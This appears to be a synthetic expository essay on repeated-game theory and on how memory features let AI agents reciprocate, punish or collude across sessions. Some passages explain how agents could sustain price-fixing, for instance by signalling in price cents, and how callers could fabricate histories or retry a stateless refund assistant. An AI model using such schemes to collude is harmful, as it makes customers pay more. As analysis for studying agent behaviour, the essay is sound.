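# Memory and cross-session state as preconditions for reciprocity, punishment and collusion by AI agents

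## What is a history-dependent strategy, and why can a stateless assistant not follow one?

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice many times, as when two shops set their prices every morning or two companies trade every month. Economists use the idea to explain why self-interested parties often keep their word without a court to make them. In a single encounter, a party that cheats keeps the gain. If the parties will meet again, the other side can punish the cheating next time, and that prospect can keep both sides honest. The same threat can hold shops to a price-fixing agreement, which makes their customers pay more.

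Reciprocity, punishment and collusion require reacting to what happened earlier, and so require some access to it. People can use their memories and firms their records, but AI agents that run on language models (programs in which a model reads a situation and chooses what to do) often start each session, or continuous run, with nothing from earlier sessions. Whether such agents can reciprocate, punish or collude therefore depends a good deal on what memory their designers give them and what else in their surroundings can serve the same purpose.

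### One round and many

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices earn them these points, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

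If the two play repeatedly, each single interaction is the *stage game* and the whole sequence is the *repeated game*. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) gives the usual formal definitions of history and strategy. A *history* is the list of everything the players did in the rounds so far. A *strategy* is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions, with an entry for every possible history, including those that never occur. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a full strategy has 4¹⁰ entries, about a million, for the eleventh round alone.

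The strategies anyone would want to use can be stated as short rules. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. Both are *history-dependent*, meaning that the next action varies with the history. "Always defect" is also a strategy, but it prescribes the same action after every history.

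Whether grim trigger keeps two players cooperating depends on how much they care about later rounds. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a point one round later counts against a point now. At δ = 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 and a point the round after is worth 0.81. Against grim trigger, a player who cooperates throughout earns 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and cooperating is at least as good when

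3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is a milder threat and needs more patience, δ ≥ 2/3, because a player can defect once, receive 0 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma that also has a threshold of 1/2, below which constant defection is the only equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, there is another equilibrium below 1/2. Two players can take turns exploiting each other, receiving 5 one round and 0 the next, and the threat of ending this arrangement is enough to sustain it when δ ≥ 1/4. That threat also works only if each player can see whether the other took the last turn as agreed.

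Cooperation under grim trigger is one case of a far more general result, the *folk theorem*. If players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than their *minmax* payoff can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, since a player who faces a defector can always defect too. The equilibrium payoffs need not be fair. A could defect in every second round while B always cooperates, for averages of 4 and 1.5, and B would still do better by accepting this than by triggering permanent defection.

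In the basic proof that Fudenberg and Maskin present, everyone keeps to the agreed actions until some player deviates, and then the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever, which outweighs any one-time gain. But carrying out the punishment may hurt the punishers, so a rational deviator might not believe the threat. An earlier version by the economist James Friedman avoids this problem by having everyone fall back on an equilibrium of the stage game, from which no player wants to depart. (In the prisoner's dilemma, both punishments are mutual defection.) For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin get the full result with punishments that last a set number of rounds, after which the players return to the agreed actions. All of these strategies require a player to tell a history with a deviation from one without, though sometimes this takes surprisingly little memory of the past.

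The theorem also requires a game with no known last round. If both players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, both defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they also defect in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can survive a known end if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Yang and Rinard give an example with only two rounds. One player could gain an extra point in round one but refrains because the other would respond in round two by choosing the equilibrium that leaves the first player two points worse off. This threat works only if the second player can find out what happened in round one.

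### What a language model has to go on

A language model can be treated here as a function. It takes in text and uses its weights, the numbers set by training, to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The weights do not change during this process, so two calls with the same text give the same probabilities for the next token, although the replies may differ because tokens are drawn at random.

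A stateless assistant can refer to earlier messages in a chat because the software sends the transcript again with each request. In the example code in OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, the program keeps a list named "history", adds each reply and each new question to it, and submits the whole list with the next request. Anthropic instructs developers to do the same in *Using the Messages API*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, because the interface is stateless by default. It adds that developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The model's past in a conversation is therefore whatever text the caller supplies, true or not. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to repay good turns and punish bad ones, because whoever controls the prompt can invent a history in which they always behaved well.

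Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI has conversation objects that a developer can reuse in later sessions or on other devices. Anthropic has a test version of message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. This saves developers from resending everything, but the model still seems to work from the same text. OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier tokens as input when a developer chains responses together. The context window also limits how much past text a model can use, because it caps the combined input and output that the model can handle in one request.

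A *stateless* assistant carries nothing over from earlier sessions, so it applies the same policy whenever it receives the same input. Each new session starts with an empty history unless someone supplies one. If every session opens with the same situation, the assistant's strategy, in repeated-game terms, prescribes the same behavior after every history of past sessions, as "always defect" does. The assistant therefore cannot play tit-for-tat across sessions, because tit-for-tat depends on what the other player did last time.

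Game theorists say a player has *imperfect recall* when it loses information it once had, and some of them think AI designers will often want this. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) mentions privacy as one reason. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about the people it turned down. The term also covers an agent that runs as several copies in the same environment, where one copy does not know what another has just found out. This case matters for reciprocity because a popular assistant may run in thousands of sessions at once, and a counterpart who cheats one copy can turn to another before the first conversation ends.

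### No memory, no punishment

Suppose an assistant meets the same counterpart once per session and cooperates each time with probability p. It has no information about earlier sessions, so p cannot depend on them. A counterpart who cooperates earns 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 3p. A counterpart who defects earns 5 with probability p and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more in the current session, and it does not reduce later payoffs because p stays the same whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart's best reply is to defect in every session.

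Unlike the grim-trigger calculation, that comparison does not involve the discount factor. Against grim trigger, a player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so a patient player cooperates. Against a constant p, defecting causes no later loss, so the player's patience does not affect the choice.

If both sides are stateless and each cares only about its own payoff, each faces an opponent that cooperates with a constant probability p. Each does best to defect, so they repeat the stage-game equilibrium every time they meet. Collusion fails for the same reason. A seller who cannot find out that a rival undercut the agreed price last week cannot respond to it, so the rival has no reason not to undercut.

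This may not carry over to actual agents, because it assumes that only payoffs matter, which looks shaky for language models. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 agents move around a plane and play a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was near. All ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old. The prompt told each agent to maximise its cumulative payoff. The payoffs were 2, 1, −1 and −2, so defecting earned one point more than cooperating whatever a neighbour did (before a discount for distance). The agents still cooperated about 90 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no record of past play.

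That figure is hard to interpret, because even with the history removed, the prompt showed each neighbour's current strategy. This gave an agent some information about past play, so it could see who was defecting and respond in kind or move away. Still, Hishiki and colleagues also describe a cooperative disposition in Gemini, and training a model to be helpful probably affects how it plays. If an assistant cooperates out of disposition, it isn't reciprocating, because it would also cooperate with a cheat. The temptation to cheat it is also at its largest, since 1 + p reaches its maximum of 2 when p = 1.

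The argument also assumes that the agent has only the history to react to. A stateless assistant applies the same policy to the same input, but its input can differ from one session to the next. If it can look up yesterday's prices before it sets today's, it can respond to yesterday's behaviour without a memory of its own. Agents that can read each other's code may even be able to cooperate conditionally with no past at all. Strictly, punishment requires that information about the deviation reach the punisher by the time it acts, and storage inside the agent is one way to achieve this.

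The remaining assumption is that the rounds take place in separate sessions. Within a single session, a model has the transcript and can follow tit-for-tat or grim trigger. If the session has a fixed and known number of rounds, the unravelling argument applies. If it continues after each round with probability c, then c acts as a second discount factor, and grim trigger works when δc ≥ 1/2. For very patient players, this only requires sessions to last at least two rounds on average. But the calculation assumes that neither side controls when the session ends, and a user can usually end it at any time. A user who defects in round one, leaves, and opens a new session with an assistant that always begins by cooperating will collect 5 every time and never be punished.

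### When only one side remembers

The counterpart in that example has a memory that survives the session, and the assistant does not. Suppose an assistant handles refunds for a shop and approves a certain kind of doubtful claim in one session out of ten. A claimant who tries in twenty separate sessions has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once. A human clerk would start to become suspicious around the third attempt. The claimant can also vary the wording, note what worked and reuse it, and it will keep working at the same rate until the shop changes the model or its instructions.

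A longer memory does not always give a player an advantage. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that against a player with a short memory, any strategy that uses a longer one has a short-memory equivalent with the same expected payoff. *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) applies this result to games with more than two actions. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives a version for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In that version, one player sees the previous round and the other sees nothing. Once play has settled down, a strategy with no memory can choose each action exactly as often as the remembering player does. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player who cooperates with a constant probability p is to defect every round, which requires no memory.

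These results do not seem to cover the refund claimant, because a claimant needs only one success and has to know when to stop. The theorems also compare only strategies that the players have already settled on. They leave out how a player finds a good strategy, which is where a record of failed attempts is most useful.

Being unable to remember rules out punishment, but it can also help the side that forgets. *Conditional Recall* (2025) considers agents that can prove they will delete what they learn, for instance because they run in sealed hardware. Two parties can tell such agents what a deal is worth to them without worrying that the information will carry over into later negotiations or that protecting a reputation will hold up the bargaining.

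### Memory is not patience

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if agents remember past play as well as value future payoffs. An assistant with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 would count the loss of 2 points in every later round as a loss of 198, against a gain of 2 from defecting now, so it has a strong reason to want lasting cooperation. But if it cannot see whether its counterpart defected in the last round, it cannot protect that cooperation by threatening to punish defection. An agent with complete records and δ = 0.3 can punish defection, but a grim-trigger threat will not deter it from defecting itself.

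Deterring player A from defecting requires A to be patient and player B to have memory. A study of two agents therefore needs to assess patience and memory for each agent separately rather than for the pair as a whole.

In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), one patient player meets a series of opponents who care only about the current round and remember only the last K rounds. If K is at least 1 and the opponents think the player might be committed to a certain action, a sufficiently patient player can secure roughly what it would earn if everyone knew it was committed, by taking that action in every round. A stateless assistant could follow this strategy because the action is the same whatever happened before, so only the opponents need memory. The result covers only some kinds of game, and it doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent who cares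 only about the current round defects even against a certain cooperator. It does apply to a seller whose customers buy when they expect good quality. A stateless assistant that always delivered could build a good reputation there, though it could never punish a customer who cheated.

### Where state can lie

A stateless assistant can respond to the past only if it has access to information about it. The most direct source is the prompt, since the model can act on any text there about earlier dealings. An external store, such as a notes file or a database, keeps text between sessions, but it helps only if the agent or the software around it reads the text back into the prompt. The weights can absorb earlier dealings if a developer runs a new round of training on them, though OpenAI needs customers' explicit consent to train on data they send through its API. The environment holds state when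 past actions leave a trace that the agent sees before it acts, such as a rival's posted price. The counterpart may also keep its own records and present them, but then the assistant's knowledge of the past depends on what the counterpart chooses to show.

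## How much memory do folk-theorem strategies need?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who can see a single past round can already help to sustain cooperation. Game theorists call a strategy *memory-one* if it uses only the outcome of the last round. There are four possible outcomes, so the whole strategy is a list of four moves plus an opening one. With C for cooperate and D for defect, three well-known strategies look like this:

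| Last round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C | C | C |
| Only the other player defected | D | D | D |
| Only this player defected | D | C | D |
| Both defected | D | D | C |

Grim trigger in this form depends only on whether both players cooperated in the last round. Once somebody defects, both players defect in every later round, so the last round always contains a defection and the players don't need to remember the original one.

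Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). If two players use it and one of them defects, both defect in the next round and then both go back to cooperating. The punishment lasts one round. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. A defector gains T − R now and loses R − P one round later, so the threat works when

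T − R ≤ δ(R − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this becomes 2 ≤ 2δ, which is false for every discount factor below 1. If T is 4 instead of 5, the condition becomes 1 ≤ 2δ, and win-stay-lose-shift works from δ = 1/2 upward.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. In their model, two players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy, and a strategy passes if two players who both use it would never want to change. Always defecting passes at any discount factor δ. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift pass if the players are patient enough. Tit-for-tat fails except at particular exact payoff values, although it deters defection when δ is at least 2/3. After a defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and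 average 2.5 per round. Above δ = 2/3, the wronged player does better to forgive and return to 3 per round, so it has no incentive to carry out the threatened retaliation.

Remembering a second round lets a version of win-stay-lose-shift sustain cooperation at the original payoffs. The original strategy amounts to cooperating unless the two players' moves differed in the last round. If they instead cooperate unless their moves differed in either of the last two rounds, the punishment for defecting lasts two rounds. The defector then loses 2δ + 2δ², which outweighs the gain of 2 when δ is at least about 0.62. With three rounds the threshold is about 0.54, and longer memory lowers it further towards grim trigger's 1/2 by lengthening the punishment, which still ends.

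Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, state a general version for two players. Patient players can sustain the same outcome in every round by remembering only a fixed number of past rounds, provided that outcome gives both more than their minmax payoff. If one player alone departs from the agreed outcome or from the mutual punishment, the result matches neither of these, so the other player notices at once.

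These equilibria also survive when players have more memory than they need. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) proves that strategies which are best replies to each other among short-memory strategies remain so when both players can also choose longer-memory ones. If the opponent's next move depends only on the last round, earlier rounds cannot affect anyone's future payoff, so remembering them cannot improve a player's reply.

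### Storing the past in the last move

A price can carry far more information than a choice between C and D. Suppose two shops have agreed to charge 10.00, and to answer any undercutting with three days at about 7. A shop that can see only yesterday's prices needs to know how many days of punishment are left. The shops can put that number in the cents, charging 7.03, then 7.02, then 7.01, and then 10.00 again. The cents hardly affect profits, and neither shop needs a record of its own.

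Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Repeated games with one-memory*. If the action sets are rich enough, roughly as prices are, patient players can reach the folk-theorem payoffs while remembering only the previous round. With two players, the result also requires a common punishment that works for both. This is useful when the players can't tell who deviated. For example, if one shop charges 7.02 and the other 7.01, somebody has departed from the plan, but the prices alone do not reveal who.

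When players have only a few actions, they cannot make small variations in what they play. Barlo and colleagues also give examples of equilibrium payoffs that one-round memory cannot support. In some games with few actions, it supports no efficient outcome, even when the discount factor is close to 1. (An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.) The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions per player, so each round has four possible outcomes. Grim trigger works with one-round memory because mutual cooperation is the same outcome every round, but a more complicated strategy has to keep track of its state using only those four outcomes.

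### Why a longer window may not help

*The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) shows with a simple example that letting players see more rounds can fail to solve the problem, however many rounds are added. Two players take turns exploiting each other, and if memory is unlimited, the threat of permanent defection sustains this pattern for δ ≥ 1/4. If players see only a fixed number of recent rounds, the natural rule is to keep alternating when those rounds show unbroken alternation, and to defect otherwise.

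Suppose the players see only the last three rounds, which were DD, CD and DC, where CD means that A cooperated and B defected. B defected in the DD round when it should have cooperated, so the rule prescribes defection. But the DD round will drop out of view after the next round. If A cooperates in that round while B defects, both players will then see CD, DC, CD, which shows no deviation, and alternation resumes. A gets 1 point less in that round, but then gets 5 points in the following round and every second round after it, instead of 1 point per round forever. A gains from this whenever δ is above 1/4, which is also when the alternation is worth keeping in the first place, so A will not carry out the punishment.

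The players could amend the rule and resume alternating after DD, CD, DC, but this only moves the problem one round closer to the offence. After a window that ends in DD, CD, B can cooperate and produce the DC that completes the record the amended rule forgives. If the players also forgive DD, CD, A can cooperate immediately after the DD to produce that record. In the end the alternation has to continue straight after a refusal, and then B loses nothing by refusing its turn to be exploited. The argument works for any window length. It resembles the unravelling of a game with a known last round, except that here the players know when the refusal will drop out of the window.

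Mailath and Olszewski find the same failure with temporary punishments. If the players restart the alternation after three rounds of mutual defection, then two rounds after a completed punishment the last three rounds are also DD, CD, DC. A player who remembers only three rounds therefore cannot distinguish a completed punishment from a faked one.

When there are three or more players, they may also be unable to tell from the window who the offender was. Barlo and colleagues construct a three-player game in which any player could produce the same outcome by defying their own punishment. If the window contains only that outcome, the players know that someone deserves to be punished but can't tell who.

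### Signals that nobody can fake alone

The folk theorem still holds, because the players can choose a better path. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016), in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, proved that patient players with a finite window can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels. The main version uses pure strategies and pure-strategy minmax payoffs. In the draft's statement of the theorem, the window length needed depends on how close the players want to come, but not on which payoffs they are aiming for or on the discount factor once that is high enough.

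The method inserts a recurring pattern, which the paper calls a signal sequence, into the agreed path. For the alternating players, the cycle could be CC, CC, DD, DC, CD. They follow it as long as they can find the two CCs in their window, followed by the right moves. Otherwise they both defect until mutual defection fills the window, and then they start again with CC. A player cannot escape punishment by faking the signal, because CC requires both players to cooperate and the other one is defecting.

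The DD and the second CC both prevent a deviation by A from being mistaken for the start of a new cycle. Without the DD, the players would move directly from CC, CC to DC. If A then cooperated instead of defecting, the result would be another CC, which would look like a fresh signal. If the pattern began with only one CC, A could cooperate after CC, DD, when DC is due, and the resulting CC would count as the start of a cycle.

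The signal lowers each player's average from 2.5 points per round to 2.4, since the five-round cycle gives each player 12 points. If the players follow the signal with ten rounds of DC and ten of CD, they average 57/23, or about 2.48. But they then need to see slightly more than 23 rounds, because the last signal may be that far back.

The construction is much more complicated with more than two players. Each player's punishment needs its own signal, which the others recognise by how often a certain outcome repeats. A player who disrupts the signal for their own punishment makes that punishment longer.

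A simpler solution uses the round number. In a construction by Mailath and Olszewski, every T-th round is an announcement round. If nobody has deviated since the last one, everyone plays an agreed action, and the cycle continues for another T rounds. If somebody has deviated, the others withhold that action and play a stage-game equilibrium until the next announcement round. The players never need to look back further than T rounds, but they must know which round it is. This may be the easier requirement for a language-model agent, since the software can put the round number in every prompt.

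These theorems establish that suitable strategies exist, but not that anyone would find them. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem for Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much it estimates each action will earn in each situation and updates it from experience. In the paper, the situation is a window of recent play. If the tables start close enough to a bounded-memory equilibrium and the updates are small enough, the programs keep playing that equilibrium with high probability. Almost any folk-theorem outcome, including very collusive ones, can therefore persist among such programs. The result does not establish whether programs that start with arbitrary tables would reach such an equilibrium.

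### A window and a running count

A player with *bounded recall* sees a fixed-length window of past rounds in full. A player with *finite-state memory* instead keeps a summary that can take a fixed number of values, and updates it after every round. Game theorists model the second kind as a finite automaton, which has a set of states, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and what happened in the latest round.

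The rule "defect for good after the other player's second defection" needs only three states, for zero, one, and two or more defections so far, but no finite window of recent rounds is long enough to implement it. If the other player defects once and then cooperates for longer than the window, the first defection drops out of view. When the other player defects again, a player who sees only the window cannot tell whether this is the first defection or the second.

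Mailath and Olszewski give an exact test for such cases. An automaton has bounded recall of length L only if the last L rounds of play determine its current state, whichever of its possible states it was in before them. The counter fails this test for every L because any number of rounds of mutual cooperation leaves it at zero if it started at zero and at one if it started at one.

Conversely, Ueda notes that every deterministic strategy with a finite window is a finite automaton, because each possible content of the window can serve as a state. A ten-round window in the prisoner's dilemma gives about a million states, but a player with that window still cannot reproduce the behavior of the three-state counter.

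This also explains why Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, write that grim trigger does not have finite memory, even though one remembered round seemed to be enough. They mean the original rule, which defects forever after the first offence, whatever happens next. The memory-one version returns to cooperation if both players mistakenly cooperate in the same round of a punishment. Otherwise the two versions behave alike. As an automaton, the original needs only two states.

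For an AI agent, the difference is roughly that between keeping a transcript and keeping a note. An agent that receives the last fifty messages has bounded recall, and so does an agent whose records the operator deletes after thirty days. An agent that carries forward the line "broken agreements: 1" and updates it correctly can count offences over years without a transcript. A long transcript therefore does not guarantee that an agent can punish, and a short summary can be enough if it distinguishes the histories that call for different responses. A note that reads "relations are friendly" both after no breaches and after one breach merges two states that the three-state rule needs to keep separate.

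A wrong count in a summary can stay wrong forever, whereas a wrong entry in a window drops out after a fixed number of rounds. Theoretical work that Mailath and Olszewski build on finds a similar difference when each player sees a slightly different version of what happened. Strict equilibria with bounded recall survive if the differences are rare enough, while those with unbounded recall typically do not. Two agents that keep separate notes are in much the same position. If one has recorded a breach and the other has not, they may never again agree on whether a punishment is under way.

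### Noise, passing customers and the cost of memory

The results so far assume that players see exactly what the others did. Often they see only a noisy public signal, such as sales figures that may drop because a rival cut its price or because demand was weak. In *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring*, Cole and Kocherlakota (2001) found that in some of these games, but not all, a long enough finite memory gives the same equilibrium payoffs as an unlimited one. In certain versions of a noisy prisoner's dilemma, players with any finite memory always defect in the class of equilibria they studied, at every discount factor, while players with unlimited memory can do better.

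Hörner and Olszewski (2009), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, regard this result as an artefact of an extra restriction, presumably that both players must act alike after every public history. They prove that the folk theorem holds with finite memory under noisy public monitoring too. In the 2006 draft, the proof alternates long stretches of ordinary play with short stretches in which the players use their moves to signal what should happen next. The players can then forget the earlier play. Since the moves are hard to observe, the players repeat each message until it is probably clear.

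The draft's result, however, requires at least as many distinct public signals as combinations of actions, which means four for the prisoner's dilemma, and a random draw that all players can see. The memory used in its construction also grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and Hörner and Olszewski did not know whether that could be avoided. With perfect observation, one window length works for all sufficiently patient players, so noise seems to increase the memory needed considerably, even where the folk theorem still holds.

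Bounded memory can also matter a great deal when one lasting player meets a series of opponents who each play once. Barlo and colleagues report that in Liu and Skrzypacz's (2010) model of this setting, limited memory leaves only the equilibria of the stage game. That result assumes everybody knows what the lasting player wants. A patient player can still build a reputation among opponents who remember as little as one round if they think the player might be committed to a certain action. The result also depends on more than the length of memory, because Liu and Skrzypacz let players respond only to the other side's past actions, while grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift require players to know their own last move as well.

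Players might also prefer to use less memory. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) let players choose automata, and assumed that each player picks, from the automata that achieve the highest possible payoff, the one with the fewest states. If nobody deviates, an automaton never uses a state that exists only to punish, so its owner can remove that state without lowering the payoff, which also removes the threat. Punishing states therefore survive only if they are also used when nobody deviates.

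This shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can mix CC with DD over time, or CD with DC, but they cannot combine the two pairs. Permanent cooperation and taking turns both remain possible, but an unfair arrangement where A defects every second round while B always cooperates is no longer an equilibrium.

Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, recover the full range of payoffs in two-player games by giving each state a small cost, which players weigh against their payoffs, and by letting players choose their automata at random. The cost stops a player from adopting an enormously larger automaton to gain one cent, as they would in the earlier model. In the construction, players first punish each other for a while, so that the punishing states are in use. They then play a long meaningless sequence and finally settle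 into the agreed cycle, which reuses states from that sequence. Because the states they reuse are chosen at random, an opponent does not know where a deviation would go unnoticed. As the cost per state shrinks towards zero, patient players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above minmax.

Of the two models, Abreu and Rubinstein's seems closer to what happens when software compresses an agent's notes. An instruction about how to respond to a breach goes unused if there has never been a breach, so a process that keeps only what the agent has recently used could delete it. That would remove the deterrent, but the agent would appear to behave the same until somebody tested its response to a breach.

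### When one side remembers more

Press and Dyson showed that a longer memory gives no higher expected payoff against a given memory-one player. To see why, suppose B uses only the last round and A uses the last hundred. After each of the four outcomes of a round, A cooperates with some average frequency over the long run. A could instead ignore the other ninety-nine rounds and cooperate at random, matching its old frequency after each outcome. Because B responds only to the last round, the four outcomes would occur as often as before, and A would earn the same average payoff.

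However, A has to know how B plays to calculate the frequencies. The equivalence also concerns a two-player game. With three or more players, those with longer memories can gain an advantage by coordinating against one with a shorter memory.

Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1, and C names a number at the same moment. C scores a point unless A and B both choose the number that C did not name. If A and B choose independently, their best strategy is for each to toss a coin. Both then choose the other number a quarter of the time, so C averages 3/4. If they could always pick the same unpredictable number, C would average only 1/2. If A and B remember more rounds than C, they can approach this lower average by basing their choices on a pattern in rounds that C has forgotten, so that each knows what the other will choose but the numbers look random to C.

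Mailath and Olszewski report from earlier work that such hidden coordination can push the forgetful player's payoff below the ordinary minmax level, which assumes that the opponents act independently. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, prove that the amount of coordination is at most proportional to the punishers' recall divided by their target's. Punishers who remember far less than their target can therefore hardly coordinate this way, but an agent with a short window has no such protection against agents with complete logs.

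## What do memory features carry from one session to the next, and can notes sustain reciprocity?

A single line such as "broken agreements: 1" can be enough for an agent to punish a breach in a later session, provided the agent reads it then. Several products can now carry such notes between sessions, but their developers built them to save users from repeating themselves, not to track whether a trading partner keeps its agreements.

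### What ChatGPT and Claude carry over

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, the user's standing instructions and connected apps such as Gmail. A saved memory is a detail that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or ChatGPT saved because it seemed useful. It is stored separately from the chat it came from, so deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory. Information from past chats is less stable, because the system revises which details are worth remembering. A newer version of the feature replaces the explicit list of memories with a broad summary that the system keeps updating.

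ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to keep in mind, since it does not remember every detail of past chats. Users can correct or delete remembered information, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place.

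Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two features. The memory feature saves individual topics during a chat, and the next conversation can already use them. Chat search, available to paying users, searches old conversations on request. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages relevant to a query and adds them to the prompt.

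An older version of Claude's memory, still in use on some Enterprise plans, writes a summary of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. If a supplier breaks a promise in the morning, an afternoon session may still start with the old summary, unless the user has told Claude to remember what happened.

Groups can also share a memory store. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes shared projects, in which up to 100 people work with the same chats, files and instructions. Chats in a shared project can draw on one another, but not on any member's personal memories. Members with edit access can rewrite the instructions and remove files. Any member can delete a chat they own, even though it may contain the only record of a broken agreement. Users cannot see a list of what the project's memory contains.

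Anthropic offers developers who build their own agents a memory tool that gives Claude a directory of files. Claude checks the directory before starting a task, and it can create, read, update and delete the files. Of the stores described here, this one is closest to a trader's notebook, because the agent writes the entries itself and consults them before each task.

| Store | Contents | Who can change it | Which sessions can read it | When it reaches the prompt |
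|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Saved details, a running summary, material from past chats | The user and ChatGPT | The same user's chats, except in shared or project-only projects | When it seems likely to improve the answer |
| ChatGPT shared project | Chats, files, instructions | Members, depending on their access | All members' chats in the project | Instructions always, chats and files as ChatGPT selects them |
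| Claude memory | Topics from chats | The user and Claude | The same user's chats, with a separate memory for each project | From the next conversation onward |
| Claude chat search | Past conversations | The user, by deleting chats | The same user's chats, either within one project or outside all projects | When a request prompts a search |
| Claude memory tool | Files that Claude writes | Claude, and anyone else with access to the files | Any session with the same directory | Before a task starts |

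### A broken promise in two sessions

To respond to a broken promise, an agent needs an accurate record of who made the promise, what they promised and what they then did. That record has to be in the prompt when the agent chooses how to respond.

Suppose a company's agent buys 100 parts from a seller's agent at 10 each and pays in advance. The seller's agent promises all 100 within a week, but only 80 arrive, and the seller keeps the full payment. A month later, the buyer's agent opens a new session to order another 100 parts. It can pay the same seller in advance again or buy from another supplier at the same price.

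The first session ended before the delivery arrived, so its transcript contains the promise but not the breach. Even an agent that remembered its own conversations perfectly would not know about the breach. Somebody has to add the outcome. For instance, an employee might mention the missing parts in a later chat, or an agent might check deliveries and record the count.

With no memory, the buyer's agent treats the seller like any other. A few saved preferences may be worse than no memory. If the only saved note is "usual parts supplier, pays in advance", the agent starts the second session with evidence of a friendly relationship but not the reason to end it. Chat search can find both the promise and the complaint, but only if something prompts a search, and a query about ordering parts might well bring up the old price quotation instead. A summary may or may not include enough detail. From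 "Delivery problem in March", the agent can learn that something went wrong, but not whether the seller made up for it.

An agent that reads its notes file before every order can play tit-for-tat from a single line such as "paid this seller for 100, received 80, no refund". In a shared project, a warehouse employee could record the shortfall in one chat, and the agent could find it when handling purchasing in another.

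The agent does not have to find the record every time. The parts cost the seller 7 each, so it earns 300 on an honest order and 440 if it ships 80 and charges for 100. Suppose the buyer's agent skips the seller for one order whenever it finds a breach on the previous one, and that it finds an actual breach with probability r. By cheating, the seller gains 140 now and risks losing 300 on the next order, so the threat works when

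140 ≤ 300δr.

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, r has to be at least 0.52. If the note stays on file permanently and the agent refuses to deal in every session where it finds the note, an r of 0.35 is enough, even though the seller will cheat again whenever the agent misses it.

False records weaken the threat because honesty no longer fully protects the seller. If the agent also turns the seller away with probability f after an honest delivery, perhaps because it confused two suppliers, r − f must be at least 0.52 to deter a breach. An agent that catches nine breaches in ten but wrongly blames the seller after half of the honest deliveries would not deter this seller, because r − f would be only 0.4.

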